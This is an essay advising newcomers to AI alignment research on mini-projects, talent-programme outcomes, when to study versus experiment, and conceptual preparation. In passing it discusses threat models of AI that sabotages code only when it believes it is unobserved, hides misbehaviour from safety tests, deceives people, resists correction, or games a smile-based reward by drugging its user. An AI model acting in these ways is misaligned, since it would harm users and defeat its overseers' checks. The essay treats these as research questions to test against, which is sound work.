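The result, *v*, is called a steering vector. As GPT-2 Small replies to other prompts, she adds a multiple of *v* to its numbers at the same layer, changing *h* to *h* + *αv*. The larger model then rates how happy the replies sound, and the ratings should go up. Anthropic's researchers used the same basic method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they measured how its internal activity differed between test prompts and real conversations, then subtracted that difference.

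Nanda warns that the first item in each prompt tends to have abnormally large numbers, so it should be left out of the averages. Nanda also warns that if *α* is too small, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense, so newcomers should try many values.

As it stands, this mostly tests whether the newcomer can use the tools. It would be a better experiment if the newcomer also tried subtracting *v*, which should make the replies sadder, and adding a random list of numbers of the same overall size in place of *v*, which shouldn't make them happier. If the random list makes the replies just as happy, *v* has nothing special to do with happiness.

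After a few weeks of mini-projects, Nanda has people move gradually to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they review it and, by default, change projects unless the work is going really well. This rule would have helped the developer who spent 453 hours on one risky project, because it would have required a good reason to continue after the first two weeks. It will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded in its third week. That is probably an acceptable risk for beginners, since most first ideas are poor and they can return to a good one later.

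A sprint that ends without a positive result can still be worth writing up. Nanda thinks much better of a careful negative result than of a poorly supported positive one, and he says public work is a newcomer's best credential.

### What happens to people who start with projects

Nanda bases his advice on his experience supervising people. Several organisations run short, project-based programmes on a larger scale, and some have published figures on what their participants did next.

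BlueDot Impact's follow-up to its technical course, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, asks for 25 hours of work on one project, with a weekly one-hour meeting of about eight participants and an expert. Participants publish a write-up at the end, and past ones have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. BlueDot's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a post, "Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks", that audits and extends an existing test. People who aren't comfortable with code may instead write something like a reflection on an earlier course, which wouldn't require any testing. BlueDot says past graduates have found jobs, funding and collaborators through their projects, but doesn't say how many.

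Apart Research runs even shorter projects at weekend hackathons, where teams complete a safety project in about 48 hours. It invites the most promising teams to continue for several weeks or months. By November 2025 it had held 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants, who had submitted 485 reports. Even if every report came from a team of five, fewer than half of the participants contributed to one. Apart also counted 105 fellows in its longest programme, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations.

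Thirty placements from 5,000 participants is 0.6%, but this probably understates the effect, because Apart deliberately keeps only a few people after each stage and admits that it tracked little about those who attended at local sites. However, the figures come from a fundraising appeal.

Newcomers who have mostly read about AI safety can finish a first project in a weekend, though the result may not be good. In Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who arrived on the first day submitted a report, and most had never done any safety research, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Of the 13 attendees who answered a survey beforehand, nine had at most taken a course or read about the field, and only two had published any work in it.

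The most careful figures on later work concern AI Safety Camp, where teams spend a few weeks on a project with a research mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which followed 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the participants, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

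Arb's final estimate, which it holds with 70% confidence, is that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The eight are about 8% of a sample of only 101 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% by chance alone. The bigger problem, which Arb acknowledges, is that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have made the change without it. Arb also surveyed all past participants, and 4 of the 24 who replied called the camp pivotal. If none of the other 225 or so felt the same, that would be only 1.6% of all participants. Arb didn't judge the quality of anyone's research.

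*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 programmes, including Apart, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group, which would help settle how much the programmes achieve. It proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be very similar and anyone can look up later whether they work in AI safety.

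Someone who has worked with ML4Good objected that this would miss the people who matter most. They argued that a camp for 15 people exists mainly for the best three, and that nobody just below the cutoff is comparable with them. Laura Thomas-Walters, who carried out the audit, answered a similar concern from another commenter. She argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. Both could be true, since a programme might change few careers among its strongest participants and still speed up their work considerably. Kidd said that speed was MATS's main aim. ML4Good published its own impact assessment in response to the audit and hopes to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

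Even that comparison would measure the combined effect of everything a programme offers. Participants also get a mentor, colleagues, a deadline and something to put on an application, and any of these might help them more than the experiments do. Of the 20 AI Safety Camp participants who answered a question about later applications, 14 had listed their camp work on one.

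## Bias toward action and how much study should come first

A newcomer who wants to start with small experiments still has to decide when to stop studying and run one. Many mentors recommend a bias toward action, which means trying something when unsure whether to try it or prepare further. The rule is meant for someone who has finished an introductory course, has a question about chatbots that an afternoon's work might answer, and wonders whether to read another ten papers first. It doesn't apply to someone who can't program at all, because they already know what to learn next.

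In *My Research Process*, Nanda tells researchers to make a best guess from poor evidence, act on it, and change course when it no longer looks like the best option. They have to give up the hope of knowing the right next step, which he found hard himself as a former pure mathematician. He says that moving fast isn't just a matter of working long hours or cutting corners, and that careless bugs waste time later. He also tells researchers to stop and reflect regularly and, if they feel stuck, to set a timer for five minutes and list things they could try.

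Perez thinks hard work helps in experimental research, because the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works. But in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he counts productive hours, by which he mostly means time spent coding and running experiments, and says it's often easier to make those hours more productive than to add more. By that standard, a newcomer who runs experiments for 15 hours a week has a stronger bias toward action than one who reads for 60.

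The argument for the rule rests on four claims:

1. Trying something is cheap and easy to undo.
2. Trying shows newcomers what they need to learn.
3. Newcomers are readier than they think.
4. Further reading adds little.

All four are true of some newcomers and some projects, and none is true of all of them.

### How cheap it is to try

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a probability *p* that she isn't ready for a project. If she starts anyway and isn't ready, she wastes *c* days. If she studies first and was ready all along, she wastes *s* days. Starting now has the lower expected cost as long as *pc* < (1 − *p*)*s*, or

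*p* < *s* / (*s* + *c*)

If the project takes two days and the extra study would take a month (20 working days), the right-hand side is 20/22, or about 91%. She should start even if she thinks she probably isn't ready. If the project takes three months (60 working days), the figure falls to 20/80, or 25%, and she should start only if she is fairly confident she is ready. So the argument is very strong for small experiments but much weaker for long projects.

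This treats a failed project and a month of unnecessary study as equally useless, but people learn something from both. Nanda thinks that what beginners learn from trying outweighs anything else they might produce, so it's hard for them to have a really bad outcome. That is plausible for a project lasting a few days, but less so for someone who quits a job to do research, or who spends a grant on training a large model before learning how to tell whether the training worked.

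*7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), a forum post about mistakes its writers had often noticed, warns against starting work that takes three months or more without a clear theory of change, meaning an account of how the work would help. Its main example is a newcomer who sets out to get better at machine learning without knowing which problems the skill should help to solve, how long to spend on it, or what evidence should make them stop. The post also warns that people who insist on a complete account before doing anything may end up doing nothing.

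The sensible compromise is to require more justification for longer projects. An afternoon of prompting a chatbot needs only a question with an uncertain answer. Before committing three months to a project, a newcomer should be able to explain to a sceptical friend what would change if it succeeded.

The same distinction applies to borrowed problems. *7 traps* warns newcomers against working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole, because they then don't know what a solution has to achieve. Nanda's advice to borrow a problem from a mentor is for people getting started. They mainly need to learn how to run experiments, and they can learn that from almost any reasonable problem. Someone still working on a borrowed problem a year later ought to know why it matters.

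### What an attempt reveals

Nanda's approach is to learn the bare minimum quickly and pick up the rest while doing research, because a project shows which gaps matter. Suppose a newcomer wants to know whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Within a day she finds she doesn't know how to cut the reasoning off halfway and make the model answer from there, or how to tell a real difference from noise. She can learn enough about both in a few days. If she had worked through a general mathematics syllabus first, she might have spent those days on integration, which *7 traps* says doesn't come up often in alignment work.

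But experiments only expose gaps in knowledge that cause visible problems, so people who learn only from their failures can miss flaws that make a bad experiment look successful. If the code crashes, the newcomer knows she has something to learn. But the probe that detected the word "not" scored 99.5%, and that score wouldn't have prompted its builder to read about confounding variables.

Newcomers also can't learn from running an experiment whether someone else has already run it. Nanda says that people in interpretability commonly redo existing work by accident, and that newcomers often take up techniques that were popular for a year or so before the field moved on. He doesn't mind this in mini-projects, but he expects people to check before starting anything more ambitious.

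Some reading is necessary, but it needn't take long. An hour of searching for earlier work on the same question would catch many accidental repeats, and someone experienced could spot a flawed design in a short conversation. Both take much less time than the months of general preparation that the advice is meant to prevent.

### Whether newcomers are readier than they think

The first trap in *7 traps* is believing that one has to be up to date with the literature before contributing ideas. Another is reading without confidence. Newcomers who don't understand a text tend to assume that they are stupid, but the writer may have explained the idea badly, not fully understood it, or been wrong. The post advises them to ask people they respect to explain the idea as they would to an intelligent high school student, and to be suspicious of ideas that nobody can explain that way.

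Nanda also thinks beginners overestimate how much general background they need. He reports that many people who are completely new to interpretability try a small weekend project when applying to work with him, and that those he accepts can often publish at a top conference within a few months. He picked these people from a large pool of applicants and then supervised them. Their results show that inexperience in the field needn't stop a talented person with a good mentor, but are weak evidence about people who have neither advantage.

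In other ways, newcomers overestimate themselves. Nanda warns that their sense of which problems should be easy is "wildly, wildly miscalibrated", and tells them to pick one that feels really easy and move on to something harder if it turns out to be easy. The newcomers Chan met in 2022 had ambitious plans and did not lack confidence.

A newcomer can believe both that she needs another six months of reading before she works with a model and that her first project should solve an important problem. The second belief may lead to the first, since such an ambitious project would require a lot of preparation. Choosing a much smaller project removes most of that need.

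All of this comes from mentors' impressions. A programme could check them fairly easily by asking participants how ready they feel, giving them all the same two-day task, and comparing their answers with their results. If those who felt least ready did about as well as the rest, the claim that newcomers underestimate themselves would have much better support.

### What another paper adds

Perez calls reading papers "generally not very important" because researchers usually learn less from it than from running their own experiments. He makes three exceptions:

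- A researcher starting a new project needs to know what others have already done, and may pick up useful techniques.
- If a really relevant paper comes out during a project, the researcher should read it closely.
- Some areas of alignment have a lot of relevant earlier work, such as research on backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

For a paper only loosely related to the project, he suggests reading the title, the abstract and the first figure, and usually stopping there. When a paper bears directly on the project, he recommends reading all of it, perhaps including the appendix. He calls such papers rare and "a great gift".

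The exception for new projects covers every newcomer who is about to begin one. Under Perez's advice, they would choose a question first and then read what bears on it, which may take a few days. But he is writing for people he supervises, who can ask him whether somebody has already tried an idea. He says talking to people is often better than reading for finding this out. A newcomer with nobody to ask has to learn more of this from papers.

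Nanda estimates that at least half of all papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. If he is right, someone who reads twenty papers without being able to tell which to trust has learned much less than it seems. But this is little reason to expect a beginner's own experiments to be better. Professional researchers with reviewers and colleagues wrote those papers, and a newcomer working alone has fewer people to point out mistakes.

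*7 traps* gives a different reason to read less at first. Many people find it easier to come up with certain kinds of new ideas before they know the literature, because afterwards they find it hard to ignore other people's framings of the problem. For example, many newcomers hear that alignment divides into "outer alignment" (specifying the right goal) and "inner alignment" (getting the system to adopt it), and start work on one or the other without noticing that this division is only a model of the problem. The post suggests proposing solutions to the whole problem with a few friends, finding ways to break them and trying to patch them. The solutions will probably be poor, it says, but the exercise helps people form their own views.

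Thinking about a problem before reading about it is reasonable, but many of the ideas newcomers have at that stage will be old or bad. They can get most of the benefit by spending an hour or two writing down their own answer and then looking up what others have said. Anyone who puts off reading for six months to protect their originality will probably spend much of that time rediscovering existing ideas.

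How much further reading adds also depends on how much someone has already read. The hundredth post about instrumental convergence probably contains very little that the first ten didn't. But experiments have diminishing returns too. Someone who has run forty versions of the same sycophancy test and read three papers on the subject will probably learn more from a fourth paper than from another version.

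Newcomers also read to choose a project, and the case for stopping early is stronger here. Nanda made his remark about obsessing over the optimal thing to do in reply to a recent graduate, who had asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing research areas before learning the basics of one. Nanda recommended trying some of the basics, since a weekend on a small project would teach them more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading and thinking. He made an exception for people whose main concern is which kind of research would reduce the risk from AI. Trying things helps less with that, and he thinks it's valuable to know the key recent papers in each area.

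Experienced researchers rank other people's proposals so badly that a newcomer has little to gain from spending a month ranking ideas. If she has ten ideas and can barely tell which are better, her choice will be only slightly better than a random one. She could instead spend two days on each of the five she likes most and continue with whichever went best. That takes two weeks and also gives her practice.

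### Advice that reaches the wrong people

*7 traps* ends by asking readers to consider the "law of equal and opposite advice", which Chan also attached to his own collection. It says readers can go too far in avoiding each trap, for example by never learning any of the relevant mathematics. Nanda makes a similar point about researchers' priorities. Some people get absorbed in one problem and need to get better at moving on, while others never begin because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that doesn't exist. He thinks most readers know which group they belong to and tells them to ignore the advice meant for the other.

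Readers may misjudge which advice they need. In *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, Scott Alexander (2014) argues that people tend to seek out advice that encourages what they already do, because it's easier to join a group that celebrates their tendencies than one that asks them to change. For example, a cautious person reads about the importance of a secure career, a reckless one reads about following dreams, and both become more extreme.

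In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 newcomers prepare too much and 400 rush into things. A post in favour of action persuades 20% of the first group but 60% of the second, who already lean that way. Of the 360 people who follow the advice, 240 needed the opposite. Two-thirds of those who follow it are therefore worse off, even though it was correct for most newcomers.

The selection may also work the other way in alignment. Advice about research habits mostly appears in long posts on the forums where heavy readers spend their time, so they are the most likely to see it. But they can easily read several posts about the importance of running experiments, agree with all of them, and then keep reading instead of running one.

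Alexander suggests considering the opposite of a piece of advice if roughly as many people need the opposite as need the advice, and if the reader selected themselves into the audience, for instance by being a fan of the blog. If Chan was right in 2022 that too little contact with reality was far more common in his community than its opposite, the first condition fails and newcomers from that community shouldn't reverse the advice. That was only his impression, though, and the field has changed since. According to *The problem with giving advice*, some of Alexander's commenters noted that his rule is also advice that one might consider reversing.

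A newcomer has better ways to find out. Alexander exempts feedback directed at someone personally, because the person giving it has seen what they do. A mentor who looks through a newcomer's last month of notes can give much better advice than any post. A newcomer without a mentor can review the notes herself. If she read for 60 hours and tested one belief, she should do more experiments. If she ran twenty experiments and can't say why she ran the last five, she should stop to think, and perhaps read. Richard Möhn, who concluded that he had chased results before learning the basics, might have noticed this years earlier if he had asked why each project was taking so long.

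### How much initial study mentors recommend

Mentors disagree about the limits partly because they have different goals in mind:

| Source | Time or share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's earlier guide to interpretability | At least a third of the time on code and models | Learning the basics |
| Nanda in 2025 | At most one month, or about 200 hours | Learning the basics before starting mini-projects |
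| *7 traps* | About six months to a year | Getting near the frontier of alignment knowledge |
| Long study guides in mathematics and computer science | Usually several years | A broad theoretical foundation |

Under Nanda's two rules, someone who spends a third of a 200-hour month on code gets about 67 hours of practice before the first mini-project. He allows more calendar time for people who study part-time and less for those with a head start. He also warns people not to expect to feel finished at the end of the month, which matters because those who prepare too much are usually waiting for that feeling.

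A time limit alone doesn't account for people learning at different speeds, so Nanda's earlier guide also describes what a newcomer should be able to do before moving on. For general machine learning, it's enough to write and train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He deliberately set this standard low because the goal is to know enough to learn more. For the main coding tutorials, it's enough to work through them and understand 80% of the solutions. A newcomer who can do both after two weeks has no reason to wait for the month to end. Someone who still can't do either after a month probably needs help more than time.

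The post's limit of six months to a year is an estimate of how quickly someone can catch up with the field, not a condition for starting research, so it doesn't contradict Nanda's month. The post uses this estimate to argue against completing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of recommended courses or John Wentworth's study guide, which normally take years. It recommends learning linear algebra, probability, basic machine learning and the differential part of multivariable calculus very well, and learning everything else when a project requires it.

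One commenter on *7 traps* objected that people with years of broad and deep education have often been the ones to advance new fields, and pointed out that many alignment researchers who have made important contributions have doctorates. We also don't know that being able to engage with existing research is enough, since nobody has come close to solving alignment. Newcomers who follow the short route may learn to resemble today's successful researchers and then struggle to go beyond them.

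This is a good objection to a field in which everybody takes the short route, but it's less persuasive as a reason for any particular newcomer to study for five years before trying anything. Doctoral students usually start research during their degrees, so their success isn't evidence for waiting that long. The objection also depends on having plenty of time. Another commenter replied that if advanced AI is only two or three years away, two years of preparation would use up most of the time left. If it's twenty years away, the same preparation would take a tenth of the time. People who expect advanced AI at different times can therefore reasonably disagree about how long to study, even if they agree about how people learn.

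### What classroom studies found

Nobody has randomly assigned alignment newcomers to start research early or late, but education researchers have run many controlled comparisons of practice and instruction. They usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores vary. A teaching method that raises the average score by 0.5 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 69th.

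*Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies comparing traditional undergraduate lectures with classes that included at least some active learning, such as solving problems in groups. Across 158 studies, active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations. In the 67 studies that reported failure rates, 33.8% of students in lecture classes failed or withdrew, compared with 21.8% in active classes.

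In the 16 exam comparisons that assigned students at random or switched the same students between methods, the effect size was 0.51, about the same as overall. The exam gains therefore weren't just a result of better students choosing the active classes. None of the studies of failure rates used random assignment. All the instructors who used active learning had volunteered, and reluctant ones might get worse results.

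These studies compared active learning with lectures, so they don't prove that doing beats reading. Freeman and colleagues also define active learning as activities "and/or discussion in class", so a reading course in which eight people meet to discuss the week's texts would count, even if none of them ran an experiment. The amount of activity ranged from a few quick questions, taking up 10–15% of class time, to courses without any lectures, and Freeman and colleagues didn't have enough data to tell whether more activity was better. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a newcomer should spend a third of the time on practice or most of it.

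In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) argue against leaving beginners to discover things for themselves. They attribute the problem to working memory, which holds only a few pieces of new information at once. Beginners who search for a solution without help use most of that capacity on the search and have little left for learning. Experts manage better because they can draw on knowledge they have already stored. After reviewing half a century of studies, Kirschner and colleagues concluded that teaching with minimal guidance is less effective and less efficient than teaching with strong guidance.

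Strong guidance includes plenty of practice, so it conflicts less with the advice to learn by doing than it seems to. A computing educator who discussed the research in Communications of the ACM found it unintuitive, because it had seemed obvious that people learn to program by programming. But Clark, Kirschner and Sweller (2012) want teachers to present the essential information and then have students practise using it. They object to making students discover that information for themselves. Their argument doesn't support reading for a year without practising.

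The order of instruction and practice also matters. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who tried to solve problems before the lesson and students who had the lesson first. Those who tried first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 64th percentile. The advantage grew to between 0.37 and 0.58 when teachers closely followed the principles of productive failure, Kapur's method. Students try several approaches to a problem, most of which fail, and the teacher then uses those attempts to explain the correct solution.

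The lesson afterwards is essential. Kapur told Education Week (2024) that teachers and materials don't improve students' performance unless they guide students through this process. He agrees with Kirschner and colleagues on this point. The advantage of trying first didn't appear among children in the second to fifth grades. Sinha told Tech & Learning that having the lesson first works just as well for learning a procedure, such as how to calculate a standard deviation. Trying first helps more with understanding why the procedure works and with applying it to a different kind of problem.

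Sinha and Kapur's university, ETH Zurich, tried the method in one of its courses. According to *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), about 60% of students chose to do extra exercises before the lectures, and their pass rate was 20% higher than the usual 55%. This is much weaker evidence than the controlled studies, because students who volunteer for extra work would probably have passed more often anyway.

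Students may benefit even from watching someone else fail. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (2021) describes an experiment in which some students attempted a mathematics problem before the lesson while others watched another student's entire unsuccessful attempt. The observers did better on a later test of conceptual knowledge, particularly if they already knew more about the subject. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that newcomers could learn a lot from detailed accounts of failed research. Nanda has published recordings of himself doing exploratory research, which are closer to such accounts than finished papers are.

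A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, described in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about a subject learned more with a lot of support, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while those who already knew a lot did better with less. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect.

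### How far the results apply to research

The studies support practice, but not three months of a newcomer experimenting alone, which is close to the minimal guidance that Kirschner and colleagues criticise. A newcomer gets much more guidance by reproducing a published result with the original code, because the known answer shows whether the attempt worked. Working on a mentor's problem with weekly meetings also provides guidance. If the expertise reversal effect holds for research, the mentor should gradually withdraw this help as the newcomer improves.

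Sinha and Kapur's results also suggest different orders of reading and practice for different kinds of learning. To learn a software library, a newcomer can follow a tutorial. To understand why a probe might mislead, they should probably try to build one first, spend a day or two on it, and then read a good paper on what goes wrong. This approach gives reading a larger role than Perez does, but puts most of it after the first attempt.

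The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" in these studies means knowledge of a narrow task, not the ability of an experienced professional, so someone can be an expert at one task and a beginner at another. A newcomer who has read five hundred posts may know the arguments about deceptive AI very well and still need step-by-step help to train a small model. Such people are at particular risk of choosing too little guidance because they are used to being well informed. The same applies to an accomplished physicist who moves into alignment. Nanda warns researchers from other fields to expect to relearn at least some of their instincts.

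The effect sizes are also a poor guide to research ability because classroom learning differs from research. Most of the studies tested students on material with known answers, often soon after the lesson. A researcher may work for months, without a teacher who knows the solution, on a question that turns out to have no clear answer. A method that raises exam scores by half a standard deviation could have a much larger effect on research ability or no effect at all.

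The students didn't have to choose their problems, either. Their teachers knew which problems were worth the effort and had designed the failures to be instructive. A newcomer can run a well-designed experiment every day for a year on questions that don't matter, and neither active learning nor productive failure teaches people how to avoid that.

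## Conceptual preparation and the case that it is undervalued

Conceptual preparation means studying and reasoning about what could go wrong with advanced AI and what a solution must achieve. Newcomers need it to choose questions that matter. With enough of it, they can state a threat model (a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm), say what an experimental result would show about that threat, and find the flaw in a proposed solution.

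Suppose a newcomer gives a model 500 programming tasks and it never plants a security hole. If she is worried about a system that sabotages 1% of its work at random, this is good news, because such a system would complete all 500 tasks without sabotage less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). If she is worried about a system that plants holes only when it predicts with high confidence that nobody will check, the result shows very little, because such a system would also have planted none if it detected that she was checking. If she hasn't decided which threat she is testing for, she could easily report the result as good news about both.

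Reading widely is not the same as being conceptually prepared. A newcomer can know every standard argument about deceptive AI and still not notice that her 500 tasks don't test for it. Some people who most want newcomers to think harder also tell them not to read much. TsviBT's *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* recommends Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and then "not reading very much more". TsviBT, who has worked on the problem for about a decade, thinks the field hasn't solved its main problems or even stated them well, so nobody can get the necessary understanding from other people's posts.

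### How newcomers drift towards easier problems

The case that newcomers undervalue this preparation begins with how they choose problems. John Wentworth's 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* compares most alignment research to a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, though he lost them somewhere else. A newcomer may set out to learn how people could control a system much more capable than themselves, make no progress, and move to a question about current chatbots that she can answer in a month. She can do this without ever deciding to give up the hard problem. People who switch get results, which bring funding, jobs and junior colleagues, so the next newcomers mostly meet researchers who work on easier problems.

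Some critics who share this worry think Wentworth goes too far. They point out that many language researchers once dismissed neural networks for missing the essence of language, but the networks learned to use language anyway, so research that looks shallow can solve a deep problem. However, the language researchers could see how well the networks wrote, whereas nobody can yet see how well today's methods would control a system far more capable than people.

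Newcomers don't necessarily have good ideas before they drift, either. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, Wentworth (2022) guessed that about 75% of those who come from machine learning first suggest some version of training one AI to help align another. Newcomers who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training a model on human feedback. Those with a theoretical background often reinvent ways for an AI to infer people's goals from their behaviour, as Wentworth did himself.

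He was answering people who wanted to fund almost anyone willing to try, because they expected a few of many independent bets to succeed. If 100 newcomers each had a different idea with a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 75 of them had the same idea, which would work for all of them or for none, there would be only 26 different ideas, and the chance would fall to 23%.

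Evan Hubinger, whose posts Järviniemi had studied line by line, disagreed that these were bad ideas. He called them "entire research topics unto themselves", so 75 newcomers could try 75 different things within one topic. Researchers have since pursued some of them seriously. A commenter on *Abstract advice* lists AI agents that audit other models among current alignment work. Hubinger's description is still a criticism of the newcomers, because someone who mistakes a topic for a solution doesn't know what to do next.

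Wentworth guessed that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to work that is plausibly useful. He thinks they get there sooner if they look for problems with their own plans and argue with people who see things differently, and later if they stay absorbed in the technical details of one approach. He spent about five years on related problems before turning to alignment and thinks this saved him three or four, so he doesn't necessarily recommend it to others.

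In the summer of 2022 he tried to speed up about a dozen MATS fellows. They criticised one another's plans in groups, and he encouraged them to change projects when an idea failed, which most of them did more than once. They also spent two days learning to predict his objections and a third learning to predict Yudkowsky's. His very tentative impression was that the programme saved the median participant about three years.

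That would be a very large gain for one summer, but the evidence for it is weak. Wentworth judged his own students by how mature their project ideas seemed to him, and students who have practised predicting his objections will naturally propose ideas he objects to less. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that this kind of exercise had harmed the field on average by pushing people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that he had designed the exercise to keep his views separate from the participants' own. A participant would sometimes hear his objection, say that the imaginary Wentworth had predicted it, and still disagree.

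Radford Neal raised a related problem in the comments. When an experienced person says an obstacle will stop an idea from working, the useful contribution may be to notice that the obstacle isn't real, but a newcomer used to such answers may never check. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor. Wentworth largely agreed about mentors. He gave his fellows little direct feedback on their ideas and preferred that they practise with peers, so that they would learn to find the flaws themselves.

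### Whether first projects fix a direction

Drift would matter less if newcomers could easily return to the hard problems later. TsviBT warns that people often go for years without questioning the assumptions that determine what they work on, and by then they have built their research lives around those assumptions. This could happen to a newcomer who learns the tools of one area, publishes there and gets a reference from a mentor who works in it. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Those endorsements presumably count most with people who do similar work.

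But several researchers have changed direction without much trouble. Christiano paused his theory work to help get applied work going, then returned to theory. Nanda gave up the kind of project he was known for. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators with enough experience often do well in Connector jobs, so starting with experiments doesn't rule out conceptual work later. They also found Connectors more prone to anchoring on their initial ideas. If that's right, a newcomer who begins by building her own theory may be more likely to get stuck than one who begins with experiments.

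The length of a project probably matters more than its type. A two-day throwaway project is unlikely to determine a newcomer's career, but a first job might.

### What the hardest problems cost

*Abstract advice* is for people who want to work on the core of the problem, which TsviBT takes to be designing an AGI that does what people would want, but it doesn't try to recruit them. TsviBT thinks this work is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done, that stopping AGI development is more important, and that making people more intelligent would be a better use of resources. The important problems also tend to be hard to explain to others, so people who work on them can expect less funding and mentorship, and fewer jobs and collaborators. TsviBT suggests doing some more conventional work alongside, keeping the option to leave, and accepting that not everyone is suited to it. TsviBT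 thinks that someone who decides the sacrifices are too great should say so, and that this is much healthier than taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the core problem.

One of TsviBT's main recommendations for newcomers who go ahead is to propose solutions and break them five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. A beginner might break five existing proposals, do something else for a while, come up with one or two of her own, and then break those along with a few more from the literature. TsviBT recommends starting with complete proposals because people who work on components don't learn to spot shell games, in which the difficulty keeps moving to whichever part nobody is looking at. For example, a plan to have one AI supervise another can look sound until someone asks what makes the supervisor trustworthy.

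When a proposal fails, TsviBT wants the newcomer to draw a lesson that is probably too broad, such as "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then attack that lesson too. TsviBT admits that the advice comes without evidence, and has mentored a number of people in this but doesn't know how well the mentoring worked.

### Pope and Wentworth on reasoning without experiments

The case for conceptual preparation assumes that people can tell good ideas from bad ones by thinking about them. One of Wentworth's readers worried that researchers were rejecting ideas because nobody could guarantee they would work, and might end up with only half-developed ideas. Wentworth answered that a new field always brings surprises, so a plan that fails whenever something unexpected happens will fail. Newcomers often reply that a particular failure is unlikely, without considering the other failures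 it represents. He also thought people were too quick to say that nobody knows whether an idea would work, and that they waited for an "Official Experiment" when plenty of evidence from similar cases already existed. That evidence is harder to explain to others, but he didn't think this made it less certain.

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that it is very difficult to reason correctly even with many official experiments, and nearly impossible without any. He thought the field dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. His example was an AI agent that gets a reward whenever it makes its user smile. Pope agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but nobody had clearly explained to him, in terms of how such training works, why it was bound to fail.

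Wentworth wrote that in a field as young as AI alignment, nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails. Researchers don't need proof to decide what to do. If an idea looks unlikely to work, nearly everyone should drop it, perhaps leaving one or two people to look more closely in case the rest are wrong.

This is sensible as long as people can judge which ideas are unlikely to work, but Pope doubted that they can. The studies of research predictions support his doubt, since experts did no better than chance even in a field where they had seen hundreds of results. Nobody has seen any results from a system far more capable than people. Wentworth's evidence from similar cases may be better than nothing, but he can't easily show how much better.

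Finding a way a proposal could fail is easier than predicting whether it will. An agent rewarded for smiles could get more reward by drugging its user, or by showing a doctored video to whatever counts the smiles. So the reward doesn't rule out disaster, and a designer who needs a guarantee has to look for something else. But Pope was right that this argument doesn't settle whether an agent trained this way would do either of those things.

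*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses a more general doubt about theory. Nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and the essay predicts that researchers will align these systems in much the same way. That's a reasonable inference from how people made the systems capable. But while a model that gets better at chess wins more games, a hack that teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour can improve its safety scores as much as one that removes the misbehaviour. Researchers have to think of that possibility before they can design a test for it.

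### A round of building and breaking

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between proposing an algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong, for example by producing an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if it's unlikely to come true. He also rejects algorithms that couldn't compete with unsafe alternatives. If he can't find a failure story, he makes the algorithm more specific, which usually makes such a story easier to find. An algorithm that survives this process is ready for someone to build.

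Requiring an algorithm to work in every case speeds up research, even though the standard looks impossibly high. Describing one way an algorithm could fail is often much easier than working out how it would behave in practice. The algorithm also has to work in very simple cases, which people can analyse by hand.

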